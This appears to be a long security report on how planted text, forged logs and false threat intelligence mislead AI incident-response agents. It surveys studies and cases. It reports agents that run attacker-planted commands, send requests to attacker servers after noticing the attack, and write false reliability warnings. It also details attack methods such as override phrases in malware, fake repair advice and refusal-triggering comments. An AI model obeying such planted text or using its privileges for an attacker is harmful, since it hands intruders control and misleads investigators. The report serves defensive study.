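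The biggest limitation is that all these results come from gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Susceptibility changes as developers train models against known attacks. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but the real rate was 0%. Newer models may have learned to resist false authority and structural mimicry in the same way. But the researchers used fixed texts, while a real attacker could try different wordings until one worked. The test also left out agents that can gather more evidence or take action.

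Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In July 2026, Karanjai and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 83.4% against three production models without defences. This figure is not directly comparable with those above because it covers attempts to leak information and take over the output, as well as to hide activity and create false alarms. A combination of input filters, stricter prompts and output checks cut the success rate to 8.4%.

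How much a success rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an intrusion leaves five log entries and the model judges each one separately. If the attacker had a 68% chance of hiding each entry, and the outcomes were independent, all five would stay hidden only about 15% of the time. Planting a false lead is easier, because one success may be enough. At a success rate of 8.4%, ten independent attempts would give the attacker a 58% chance of at least one success.

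Repeating the planted text may make the attack less effective, though. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 trials testing whether a planted user-agent string could make a log summariser give the attacker's email address as the contact for the incident. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of trials when one of ten log entries was planted, but in only 13.6% when several were, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise.

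The overall rate in that study was 16.1%, and the attack failed for two different reasons. The summariser first searched the logs for relevant entries and passed only those to the model. In one test with 100 entries, the search never selected the planted one, so the model never received it. In another, the search selected the planted entry every time, but the attack still never worked. A responder agent may be closer to the ten-entry case, since it often asks narrow questions such as who logged in to the file server at three in the morning. The study used five small open models, whose average rates ranged from 2.4% to 26.4%, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the models in current products.

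### Why detectors miss false claims

Attackers can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content that changes what the evidence appears to show from content that commands the reader. For example, false GPS coordinates in a photograph could mislead anyone who believes them, whereas text telling the reader to ignore the photograph works only if the reader obeys it.

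The intruder at the wholesale company could give the malicious scheduled task the name of the company's backup software and a description such as "nightly backup". That text contains no instructions, but it could lead an agent, or a human analyst, to mistake the login to the file server for backup activity.

Injection detectors look for instructions. Breitinger and colleagues cite DataSentinel as an example, which gives the model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the material under inspection stops the model from following it. A false backup description doesn't interfere with the test instruction, so DataSentinel raises no alarm. Another defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. In its developers' tests, this cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2%. But the agent's job is to draw conclusions from data,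 so a false backup description can still mislead it even when correctly marked as data.

The boundary between a claim and an instruction is not always clear. If a planted note says that someone has already checked a file and found it irrelevant, an examiner would see a claim to verify, but a model might take it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues argue that defenders cannot tell from the text alone which effect it will have.

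There is little evidence on how well false claims work without an accompanying instruction. The false authority attack in Pandey and Bhujang's test combined a claim that the entry was on an approved list with a request to mark it benign, so their results do not show which part affected the model's verdict. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model reviewing code can inspect the code itself, while an agent reading a login record may have nothing else to go on unless it looks for an independent source, such as the backup server's own schedule.

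### What the model reads and the examiner does not

Forensic examiners have dealt with manipulated evidence for decades. Breitinger and colleagues group the methods into five techniques and add the ways in which they affect a model:

- **Destruction** removes evidence before anyone can examine it, for instance by wiping a disk.
- **Hiding** keeps evidence from a reader. Encryption can hide a document from everyone, while a picture of a document hides its text from a model that cannot process images.
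- **Obstruction** prevents a reader from processing all the evidence. An attacker might crash a forensic program or supply more text than fits in a model's context.
- **Modification** alters or invents content, such as a timestamp or a chat log, so that the reader draws a false conclusion.
- **Injection** makes the reader act for the attacker. In older attacks, a crafted file took over the forensic software. Prompt injection does this to a model.

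The paper also distinguishes three readers. Deterministic tools extract files and text by fixed rules, human examiners interpret what they see, and models interpret what the tools give them. The same content can affect each reader differently. White text on a white page in a PDF is invisible to an examiner who opens the document normally, but a tool extracts it and passes it to the model. If the text tells the model to ignore a file, it is an injection hidden from the examiner.

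Breitinger and colleagues call this difference a perception gap. There is also a gap when an examiner can read text in a scanned image that a text-only model never receives. The gaps depend on the tools in use, so an examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the displayed page would see the white sentence.

Perception gaps weaken human review because a reviewer at the wholesale company could open the same PDF the agent read and see nothing wrong. People also tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work. The company would do better to compare the displayed page with the extracted text automatically and show the reviewer any differences.

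### Three demonstrations on a disk image

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated attacks with three goals. They planted notes on disk images, which are complete copies of a disk, and opened the images in Autopsy, an open-source forensic program. An MCP connection let gemma-4-12b, a small model running locally, search the evidence. The notes were ordinary text files and were not concealed.

In the first demonstration, a false note kept evidence from the examiner. The disk image held two photographs of rhinoceroses and the note, which was written to look like the output of an image classifier. It identified the animals as triceratops and included an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered that there were none. It cited the note as its reason, so a careful examiner could have caught the error.

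The model could not check the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. When the researchers added a tool that supplied images, gemma-4-12b flagged the contradiction between the note and the photographs. The tool did not help the other model they tried. The note combined a false claim with an instruction, so this demonstration cannot separate their effects either.

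In the second demonstration, the researchers used the planted note to discredit the evidence. It contained a false report of a fault in the copied disk and an instruction for the agent to record the problem in the examiner's working folder. Autopsy's connection was read-only, so the researchers added a tool that could write files, as an examiner might to let the agent save its findings. A suspect could not know the folder's location in advance, but the model found it by listing the directories it could access. It then wrote a file there warning that all the extracted data was highly unreliable. A colleague who later found that file might believe the warning and reject sound evidence.

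In the third demonstration, the researchers tried to make the agent alert the suspect. They gave it a web retrieval tool and planted a note about a quality assurance programme that required it to contact a web address before answering. The agent did so, and the request reached a server the researchers controlled. In a real case, the suspect would have learned that someone was examining the disk. The agent had considered in its written reasoning that the note might be an attack but complied anyway, so a safeguard that depended on it noticing the attack would have failed.

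Removing the extra tools would have prevented the file write and the network request, but not the wrong answer about the photographs. LM Studio, the program that ran the model, also by default asks for permission before each tool call, though the examiner can allow every call with one click.

All three results are single runs on a small local model, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. In wider testing, every attack also worked on gemma-4-26b, and some worked on three other open models. Larger models were fooled less often. Many attempts failed because the model never found or opened the note. Breitinger and colleagues suspect that the most vulnerable models are capable enough to find planted text but not to recognise deception. If so, current frontier models should do better than gemma-4-12b, but the researchers did not test large commercial models.

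A commercial forensic product gives every customer the same built-in prompts, so an attacker could obtain a copy and test planted notes offline until one works. The attacker would still need to have the same version as the investigator, because the prompts may change with each release.

### Malware written to mislead AI analysts

Malware authors have been trying to influence AI analysts since at least June 2025, when someone anonymously uploaded an unfinished program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how the program contained an order to forget all previous instructions and reply that there was no malware. The company tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1, and both ignored the order. It could only guess why the author had included the order, but expected more sophisticated attempts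 to follow.

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a Mac backdoor that the researchers link with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, a full disk and low memory, apparently to make a model abandon its analysis. Most make false claims about the analysis session, and their formatting imitates how analysis software presents material to a model. SentinelLABS did not report testing the messages on a model, so it is unclear whether they work.

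Another method exploits a model's safety training. In September 2026 the security company ESET reported a script that UAC-0099, a group with links to Russia, had used against targets in Ukraine. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), the script contains a comment with a question about how to build a nuclear weapon. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse to answer and stop before reaching the malicious code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) notes that such a refusal could work in the attackers' favour. ITmedia also describes a malicious software package that repeats one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context.

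Fetterman (2026) calls such techniques "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. Attackers have also used them in real intrusions. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the security company Mandiant responded in March 2026 to attacks by a group known as TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against AI security scanners and coding assistants.

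The wholesale company's agent would face the same risk when it read the script that the word processor launched. But comments and fake messages have little effect on conventional malware detection, which matches known patterns or watches what a program does. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) makes this point about a similar sample and describes the trick as practical against systems that send a file to a language model first. A company that also runs conventional checks can treat a refusal or an abandoned analysis as a reason to examine the file more closely, as ESET advises.

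## Can text planted by the attacker make the agent run commands?

Text planted by the attacker can make the agent run commands if the agent has a tool that can run them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models ran the attacker's command in most trials and others never did. Unlike a false verdict, a planted command can do harm without anyone acting on it, because it takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, with the agent's permissions.

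### From a log entry to an administrator's command

Suppose the intruder at the wholesale company tries to log in to the file server with a made-up username that reads like a maintenance note. According to the note, the login service has a known fault, and a script at a certain web address repairs it. The note could become a privileged action in five steps:

1. The server rejects the login and writes the username to its log, which creates the artefact.
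2. The agent requests the login records from around three in the morning, and the tool result includes the note.
3. Ordinary software adds the result to the model's context, next to the company's instructions.
4. The model mistakes the note for a documented repair and writes a tool call that downloads the script and runs it on the server.
5. The shell executes the call with the agent's administrator credentials.

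The intruder's program now runs as an administrator, even though the intruder never learned the agent's password. The first three steps happen in every investigation, so whether the attack succeeds depends on how the model interprets the note and what the shell allows.

Nakajima demonstrated such an attack on real forensic software at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference. The agent used MCP to control Velociraptor, an open-source tool that collects forensic artefacts from endpoints and can also run commands on them. MCP returns tool results in JSON, a structured format that many people had expected to keep data and instructions apart. The attacker controlled a Windows computer and planted text in a scheduled task on it. The text included closing brackets that imitated the end of the result, so that the model would not read the text after them as data.

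Nakajima describes three outcomes: hiding, misleading and exploiting. Hiding produced the false all-clear. In the misleading case, the planted text made the agent report a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as malicious, with invented reasons.

The exploit had two stages. The scheduled task contained only an instruction to open a note for the investigation, and the result of that request contained the harmful instruction. The agent then started a program that gave the attacker a shell with Velociraptor's elevated rights. In other demonstrations, the agent ran commands on a connected Linux computer and sent data out through a Velociraptor function that passes data to an AI service. At the wholesale company, the equivalent would be moving from the laptop to the file server and then copying the invoices.

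These demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from April 2025. Nakajima chose models that can run locally because investigators may not want to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider. The exploits show what an attacker could do through the agent's tools, but Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding. A Velociraptor role with fewer permissions would have blocked the exploits but would not have prevented the false reports.

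### How often models run planted commands

The most detailed figures come from *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test of agents that investigate faults in systems on Amazon's cloud. Shah wrote 42 records, such as application logs and error reports, and stored them in real cloud services. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a planted command, for example to give an account more rights, copy data out, or download and run a program. The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

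Tests on 9 and 10 April 2026 exposed eight models to each attack five times under each of three sets of instructions. The table shows the results for the instructions that allowed the agent to run commands "to investigate and fix issues". Each model had 160 trials with attacks and 50 with harmless records.

| Model | Released | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
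|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | February 2026 | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | December 2025 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
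| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Newer models generally did better, but release date predicted performance poorly. Qwen3 Coder Next came out in the same month as the two Claude models and ran a third of the planted commands.

The verbatim rate understates the danger because it excludes trials in which a model changed a detail of the planted command before running it, but the rate for any dangerous command can overstate it because a model might have chosen the same command without an attack. Kimi K2.5 ran dangerous commands in 42.5% of trials with attacks and in none with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it far more often than the verbatim rate of 11.9% suggests.

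Six of the attacks aimed to make the agent run the attacker's program, which would usually give the attacker control of the machine. These attacks succeeded in 29 of 30 trials against Llama 3.3, 29 of 30 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 22 of 30 against GPT-4o. None succeeded against either Claude model under any of the three sets of instructions.

Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and did not adapt them to each model, so a persistent attacker might do better. On the other hand, the agent could run almost any command, which many commercial agents cannot do.

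An agent built for security work can be just as easy to hijack. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested CAI, a framework for agents that look for weaknesses in other people's servers. The target server returned web pages with planted commands, and 128 of 140 attempts (91%) succeeded, taking about 20 seconds on average. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, which means only that each of the 14 variants worked at least once.

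Several variants disguised the command by encoding it. The agent decoded the text to see what it did, as a human analyst would, and then ran the command. Another variant made the agent send the attacker its environment variables, which are settings that can include access keys for other services. CAI already wrapped web content in a label telling the model to treat the content as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think this label led the model to trust the content.

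CAI's agent was instructed to exploit any weakness it found, so it was more prone to running commands than a responder agent should be. But the wholesale company's agent would also have good reason to decode the intruder's script, and it can also run shell commands.

### Recognising an attack and still running a command

A model can recognise an attack and still do something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 80% of Shah's attacks, more than any other model, but ran the planted command verbatim in 14 of 160 trials. Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command verbatim, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials. It ran none on harmless records, so the planted text probably affected its choices.

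Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret because it ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records (18%) than on records with attacks (15.6%). Some of its dangerous commands may therefore reflect a general tendency to make repairs rather than the attacks. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, a method that cannot distinguish reckless changes from sensible ones.

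In the oddest case, which Shah calls "sanitize and execute", Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address it would have sent data to, but ran the rest. This changed a setting on a production system. If an attacker includes an obviously malicious part, a model might remove it and treat the rest as safe.

The harmless records tested whether models treat any command in a log as something to run. Some were reports on resolved incidents, listing repairs that staff had already made. Llama 3.3 ran a dangerous command in 44% of trials with harmless records. The wholesale company's agent could make the same mistake with an old ticket. If staff once disabled a supplier's account and later restored it, an agent that followed the ticket would disable the account again, even with no attacker involved.

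### Why a plausible repair works better than an order

Attackers succeed more often when the planted text looks like something the agent might normally find. In five trials of each, GPT-4o never ran a planted command marked as a system override but always ran one whose text cited a made-up procedure number. Before running a planted command, Devstral 2 wrote that the logs documented the resolution.

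*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this weakness. AIOps means using AI to run IT systems, including finding and repairing faults. The attacker has no account and knows nothing about the agent, but can reach the organisation's public website or application.

The attacker first sends many faulty requests, such as requests for pages that do not exist, with planted text in every field that the application might log. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker does not have to wait for an investigation.

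The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a harmful fix. For example, it might blame the errors on a compatibility problem and recommend returning to an old version of the database software with a flaw the attacker can exploit. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the text offers the model an easy way to complete its task, rather than telling it to abandon the task.

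The researchers tried three harmful repairs on three applications, using two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. In about 90% of the trials, the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked.

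Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The hotel booking application was the hardest target, with a success rate of 82%. An attacker could write only to its logs of requested URLs, and URL encoding garbled the text. Even so, an attacker who can try again would probably succeed.

The researchers then replaced the false explanations with ten standard injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and ran each three times on the easiest target. None worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of the runs and suggested countermeasures in some. A company that tested its agent only with standard injections could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

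The agent also made the false repair more convincing. In one run, it looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not included, and added it to its explanation. An analyst who checked that detail would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the explanation.

### Changing the agent's instructions

Directly prohibiting the agent from executing fixes works well for most models. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to execute any fixes, seven of the eight ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. Llama 3.3 still ran it in 30%. No model ran a dangerous command on harmless records under this instruction.

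The prohibition on making changes does not solve the problem for an agent that has to contain an intrusion, because containment involves changing systems. The prohibition is also only more text in the context, and a model can ignore it, as Llama 3.3 did. A company that never wants the agent to make changes should remove the tools that make them.

Telling the agent to execute any fix it identified mostly increased the risk. GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it in every trial. However, Llama 3.3 ran it less often, in 19 trials instead of 29, and Shah does not explain why.

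The format of the request can matter too. Nakajima tested the hide attack with four prompts, A to D, each more casual than the last. Prompt A gave numbered steps and required an answer in an exact JSON format, while prompt D asked for a quick look and an answer of about a sentence. Each success rate in the table comes from 50 trials, for a total of 800.

| Model | Released | A: exact JSON format | B: concise evaluation | C: brief review | D: casual |
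|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 12% | 34% | 96% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | June 2025 | 0% | 44% | 72% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0% | 10% | 34% | 0% |

Nakajima says structured output reduces the attack's success rate to about 0% across all models, but gpt-oss-120B still hid the threat in 12% of trials. The improvement is still large, especially for Qwen3-235B, where the attack went from nearly always succeeding to never succeeding.

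It is less clear that the JSON format explains Prompt A's results. Prompt A also told the model which suspicious signs to look for, and its example answer marked the computer as suspicious. A model that copied the example would have scored perfectly. Trials on a clean computer would have revealed such copying, but Nakajima does not report any. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also never fooled by the casual prompt, so the effect of wording is inconsistent.

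A fixed format for the final answer also does little to control what the agent does before giving it. The wholesale company's agent could run the intruder's script during the investigation and still return a correctly formatted verdict. Nakajima measured only hiding, so the 800 trials cannot show whether prompt A would have prevented the exploits.

### Filtering out the attacker's text

Companies can also try to stop planted text before it reaches the model, but commercial products that scan for injections missed nearly all of Shah's 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one, though the classifier also flagged a harmless record. Google's Model Armor caught none, and Amazon's Bedrock filter does not inspect tool results. When Shah reported the Model Armor failure, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover such bypasses.

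The filters did detect the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format, so the timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the planted commands look routine. Filters also missed most of the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues tested. Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 detected none of them, and DataSentinel detected 15%.

Pasquini and colleagues instead propose replacing everything an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks malicious. Before the agent goes into service, their defence, AIOpsShield, sends the application many faulty requests containing a unique marker, then searches the telemetry for that marker to find the fields an outsider can fill. A language model writes a template for each kind of record to separate those fields from the rest.

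While the agent is working, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels. A planted username might become "User#12". The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 40 times. People can still inspect the original records.

None of the earlier attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. They also gave an agent 12 tasks involving ordinary faults, running each task three times with the defence and three times without. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This difference could easily be chance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a modest drop in performance. AIOpsShield can fail if the setup misses a field or if a record has no regular structure. It also does not protect against planted text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

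*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the defence blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. That result may not hold for incident response. Pasquini and colleagues assume that text from outsiders is rarely needed to repair a fault, but in an intrusion that text is often the evidence. The wholesale company could replace usernames in the login log without losing much evidence, but if it replaced the command in the intruder's scheduled task, the agent could not find out what the task does. Scripts and documents on the laptop are also too varied to fit templates.

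CAI takes a more conventional approach, with four layers of protection. It runs commands in an isolated container, searches web responses for signs of injection, blocks the creation of scripts that decode and run hidden commands, and checks both inputs and outputs. With these protections, none of 140 injection attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested the protections on the same 14 variants that had exposed the problem. One rule matches a phrase that appears in some of those variants, but an attacker could choose a different phrase. Mayoral-Vilches also helped develop CAI. The researchers do acknowledge that the defences are fragile and that each new model capability could create a way around them.

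### How newer models do

The newest models named in these studies date from February 2026, and developers report considerable progress since. In one benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers get 15 attempts at an indirect injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, they succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, all from 2026. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

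Success rates are also low for attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

These numbers depend heavily on the setting, even for the same model. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 when it worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The same model ran 8.8% of the planted commands in Shah's logs.

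OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injections in chat well but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks would reach a responder agent the same way. A good score on one benchmark may not mean better resistance overall. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark when it came out, but Anthropic judged it broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 against malicious attacks on agents.

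Outside testers have still managed to hijack recent models. In July 2026, a researcher asked Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to summarise a repository that contained only a simple description file. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that planted content led the agent to run untrusted code in some of ten trials. The agent inspected the code carefully and refused to run it in two trials, and safety classifiers triggered in four. Opus 4.8 ran the code more often.

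The security company Reco planted a fake internal note in a customer record. Fable 5 followed the note and looked up another company's sales information, even though it had been explicitly told to treat such records as data. This is a single example from a vendor, but the planted note resembled ordinary business text, like the false repairs that worked well on older models.

Responder agents may also switch models during an investigation, a risk that the benchmark scores do not reflect. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8*, veganmosfet reports that in July, Claude Code automatically switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked cybersecurity content. Almost everything a responder agent reads is cybersecurity content, so a company could choose a model for its resistance to injection and have an older, probably less resistant one read the intruder's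 text. Companies should check which model actually answers during an investigation.

The best current models would very likely refuse nearly all of Shah's planted commands. It is less certain that they would also reject a false cause and a plausible repair. The developers' figures above come from general benchmarks, coding, browsers and graphical interfaces, not from investigations in which the agent expects to find a fault and fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies here.

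### What has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have already aimed instructions at AI tools in real operations, as TeamPCP did against security scanners and coding assistants. Shah describes another case where someone tampered with an extension for the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer, adding instructions to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. The instructions reached the assistant through altered software, not through a log, and Shah does not report any resulting damage.

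The most costly known case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, though it may not have involved planted text. According to the company's initial report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers posed as recruiters in September and persuaded an employee to download a coding assignment that infected a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and "an internal AI tool" to gain control of two other engineers' devices. One of these had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy the program that began the theft. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea, which denies it.

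Binance has not said publicly what the AI tool was for or how the attackers used it to reach the other devices, and there is no indication that the tool did incident response. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers instead to a flaw in the tool, but quotes no Binance statement that mentions one. The attackers may have injected instructions, exploited an ordinary software flaw or used the access that the infected computer already had.

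If Binance's account is right, an internal AI tool helped attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the tool the new element in the attack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Segal said the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not require a language model. A responder agent with administrator rights on many machines could give an intruder the same kind of route between computers.

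There seems to be no public report of a real intruder taking over a responder agent through a log or forensic artefact. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish the details of an intrusion, and the commands would appear to come from the agent's own user account. A company could discover such a takeover only if it kept the text the agent had read alongside the commands it ran.

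## What happens when the agent relies on false threat intelligence?

An agent that relies on false threat intelligence can judge the intruder's domain harmless, block a service the company needs, or follow repair advice that does damage. The attacker doesn't have to get any text into the company's logs, because anyone can publish a blog post calling a domain harmless, even weeks before the domain is used in an attack.

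The risk is greatest for new threats. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, gave agents a forged report on each of 11 real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the false claims about seven of the eight recent vulnerabilities but rejected those about the three well-known ones.

### How threat intelligence reaches an agent

Some intelligence arrives as feeds, which are lists of indicators that software downloads automatically. Feeds commonly use STIX, a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII, a standard for sending them. A false indicator submitted by one organisation can therefore reach another's firewall before anyone has looked at it. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) warns that attackers could also flood a sharing platform with bogus entries.

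Security firms and independent researchers publish reports in ordinary prose. Reputation services return data on a single indicator, such as how many antivirus engines flag a file. The agent can also search the web, where it may find a security firm's report or a page that the intruder recently wrote.

A company may collect thousands of reports, far more than fit in a model's context. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches a few relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. Software converts each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the agent's question the same way and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The system then picks the *k* most similar passages,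 where *k* is a small number such as five.

A false passage can get a high similarity score because the score only measures whether the passage is about the question. A genuine report might mention a domain once in a list of forty. A forger who expects the agent to ask whether that domain is malicious can answer that question in the first sentence, and the forged report will often score higher.

### Why a new threat favours the forger

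When the wholesale company's agent asks about a famous ransomware group, a forged passage has to compete with hundreds of genuine ones, but there may be no genuine passages about a domain registered last week. Park and colleagues call the second situation an "information monopoly".

The agents tried to break into test systems rather than respond to incidents, but they also had to decide whether to believe a document before acting on it. Each forged document took 30 to 60 minutes to write and made a false claim, for example that a built-in protection in Microsoft's SharePoint stops a certain attack. An agent that believed this would dismiss a real vulnerability.

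The three well-known vulnerabilities included Log4Shell, which was covered in the model's training data. The eight recent ones became public after that data ended. The model rejected only one forgery about a recent vulnerability. It concerned the database Redis, and the model had enough information about the software to detect the false claim. An earlier model had accepted the same forgery.

The problem affected models from three developers. In hacking exercises where the agent had no competing source, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted all nine forgeries that Park and colleagues tried on them, and Claude accepted all five.

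Park and colleagues attribute these results to what the agent can check. Agents rejected claims that contradicted source code they had examined. When the code did not show whether a claim was true, the outcome depended on what the model had learned in training, so newer models did better. Agents accepted nearly all claims about how outside software behaves when it runs, because they could not refute them using the code or their training.

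This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Park and colleagues classified the claims partly by whether agents had accepted them, so it is unsurprising that the categories closely match the results. They also created the monopoly in some tests by withholding correct documents.

The agents could also have protected themselves better by checking the exact version of the software or running an experiment to see how it behaved, but none did. In one exercise, agents accepted a false claim about the database SQLite when the researchers handed them the forged document. An agent that searched for documents itself and had its usual tools rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it. A responder agent with a shell can make similar checks if its designers tell it to.

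### Clearing, blocking and repairing

The worst result for the wholesale company would probably be the agent judging the intruder's domain harmless. A forged post could describe the domain as a source of updates for a browser extension. If the agent relies on that post, it closes the alert and leaves the intruder on the laptop. If the post also includes advice to suppress future alerts about the domain, and the agent can edit detection rules, that one post could hide the rest of the attack.

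A false indicator can also make the agent block a legitimate service. Without breaking in, an attacker could stop the company from taking payments by submitting its payment provider's address to a public feed, if the agent then blocked that address. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Malware often contacts a popular website to check that it has an internet connection, and a careless analyst may list that website as an indicator.

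An agent that follows harmful repair advice carries it out with its own privileges. A forged guide could lead the agent to install malware presented as a "removal tool", or to uninstall the backup software on the false claim that the ransomware hides there. The agent has more reason to follow a repair guide than instructions hidden in logs, because it went looking for the guide and only came across the instructions.

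Companies are likely to notice a wrongly blocked service much sooner than a wrongly cleared threat. Customers will complain within minutes if the agent blocks the payment provider, but the company may not notice that the agent cleared a malicious domain until attackers have encrypted its files. A company that judges its agent by complaints will therefore underestimate how often the agent clears real threats.

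### What a lookup reveals to the intruder

Looking up an indicator can alert the intruder to the investigation. AA20-245A, a joint advisory from five agencies, warns against probing the attacker's infrastructure, but an agent can reveal itself without visiting the attacker's website.

Even looking up a domain name's numerical address can alert the intruder, because the query may reach a name server that the intruder runs. If the malware uses a different subdomain for each victim, the intruder can identify which victim is investigating when a query comes from an unusual place.

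Uploading files carries a similar risk. An agent can search VirusTotal for a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, without sending the file. If the agent uploads the file instead, VirusTotal shares it with security companies and paying customers. An intruder who made a different version of the malware for each victim can keep searching for each version's hash. When one appears, the intruder knows which victim has found the malware and may wipe evidence or start encrypting early.

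An upload can also expose the company's information. The malicious attachment might be a genuine invoice with a program added, and a web address from the logs might contain a customer's password reset code. Some services that scan web addresses publish the results by default, so anyone could find and use the code.

### Can people and software recognise a forgery?

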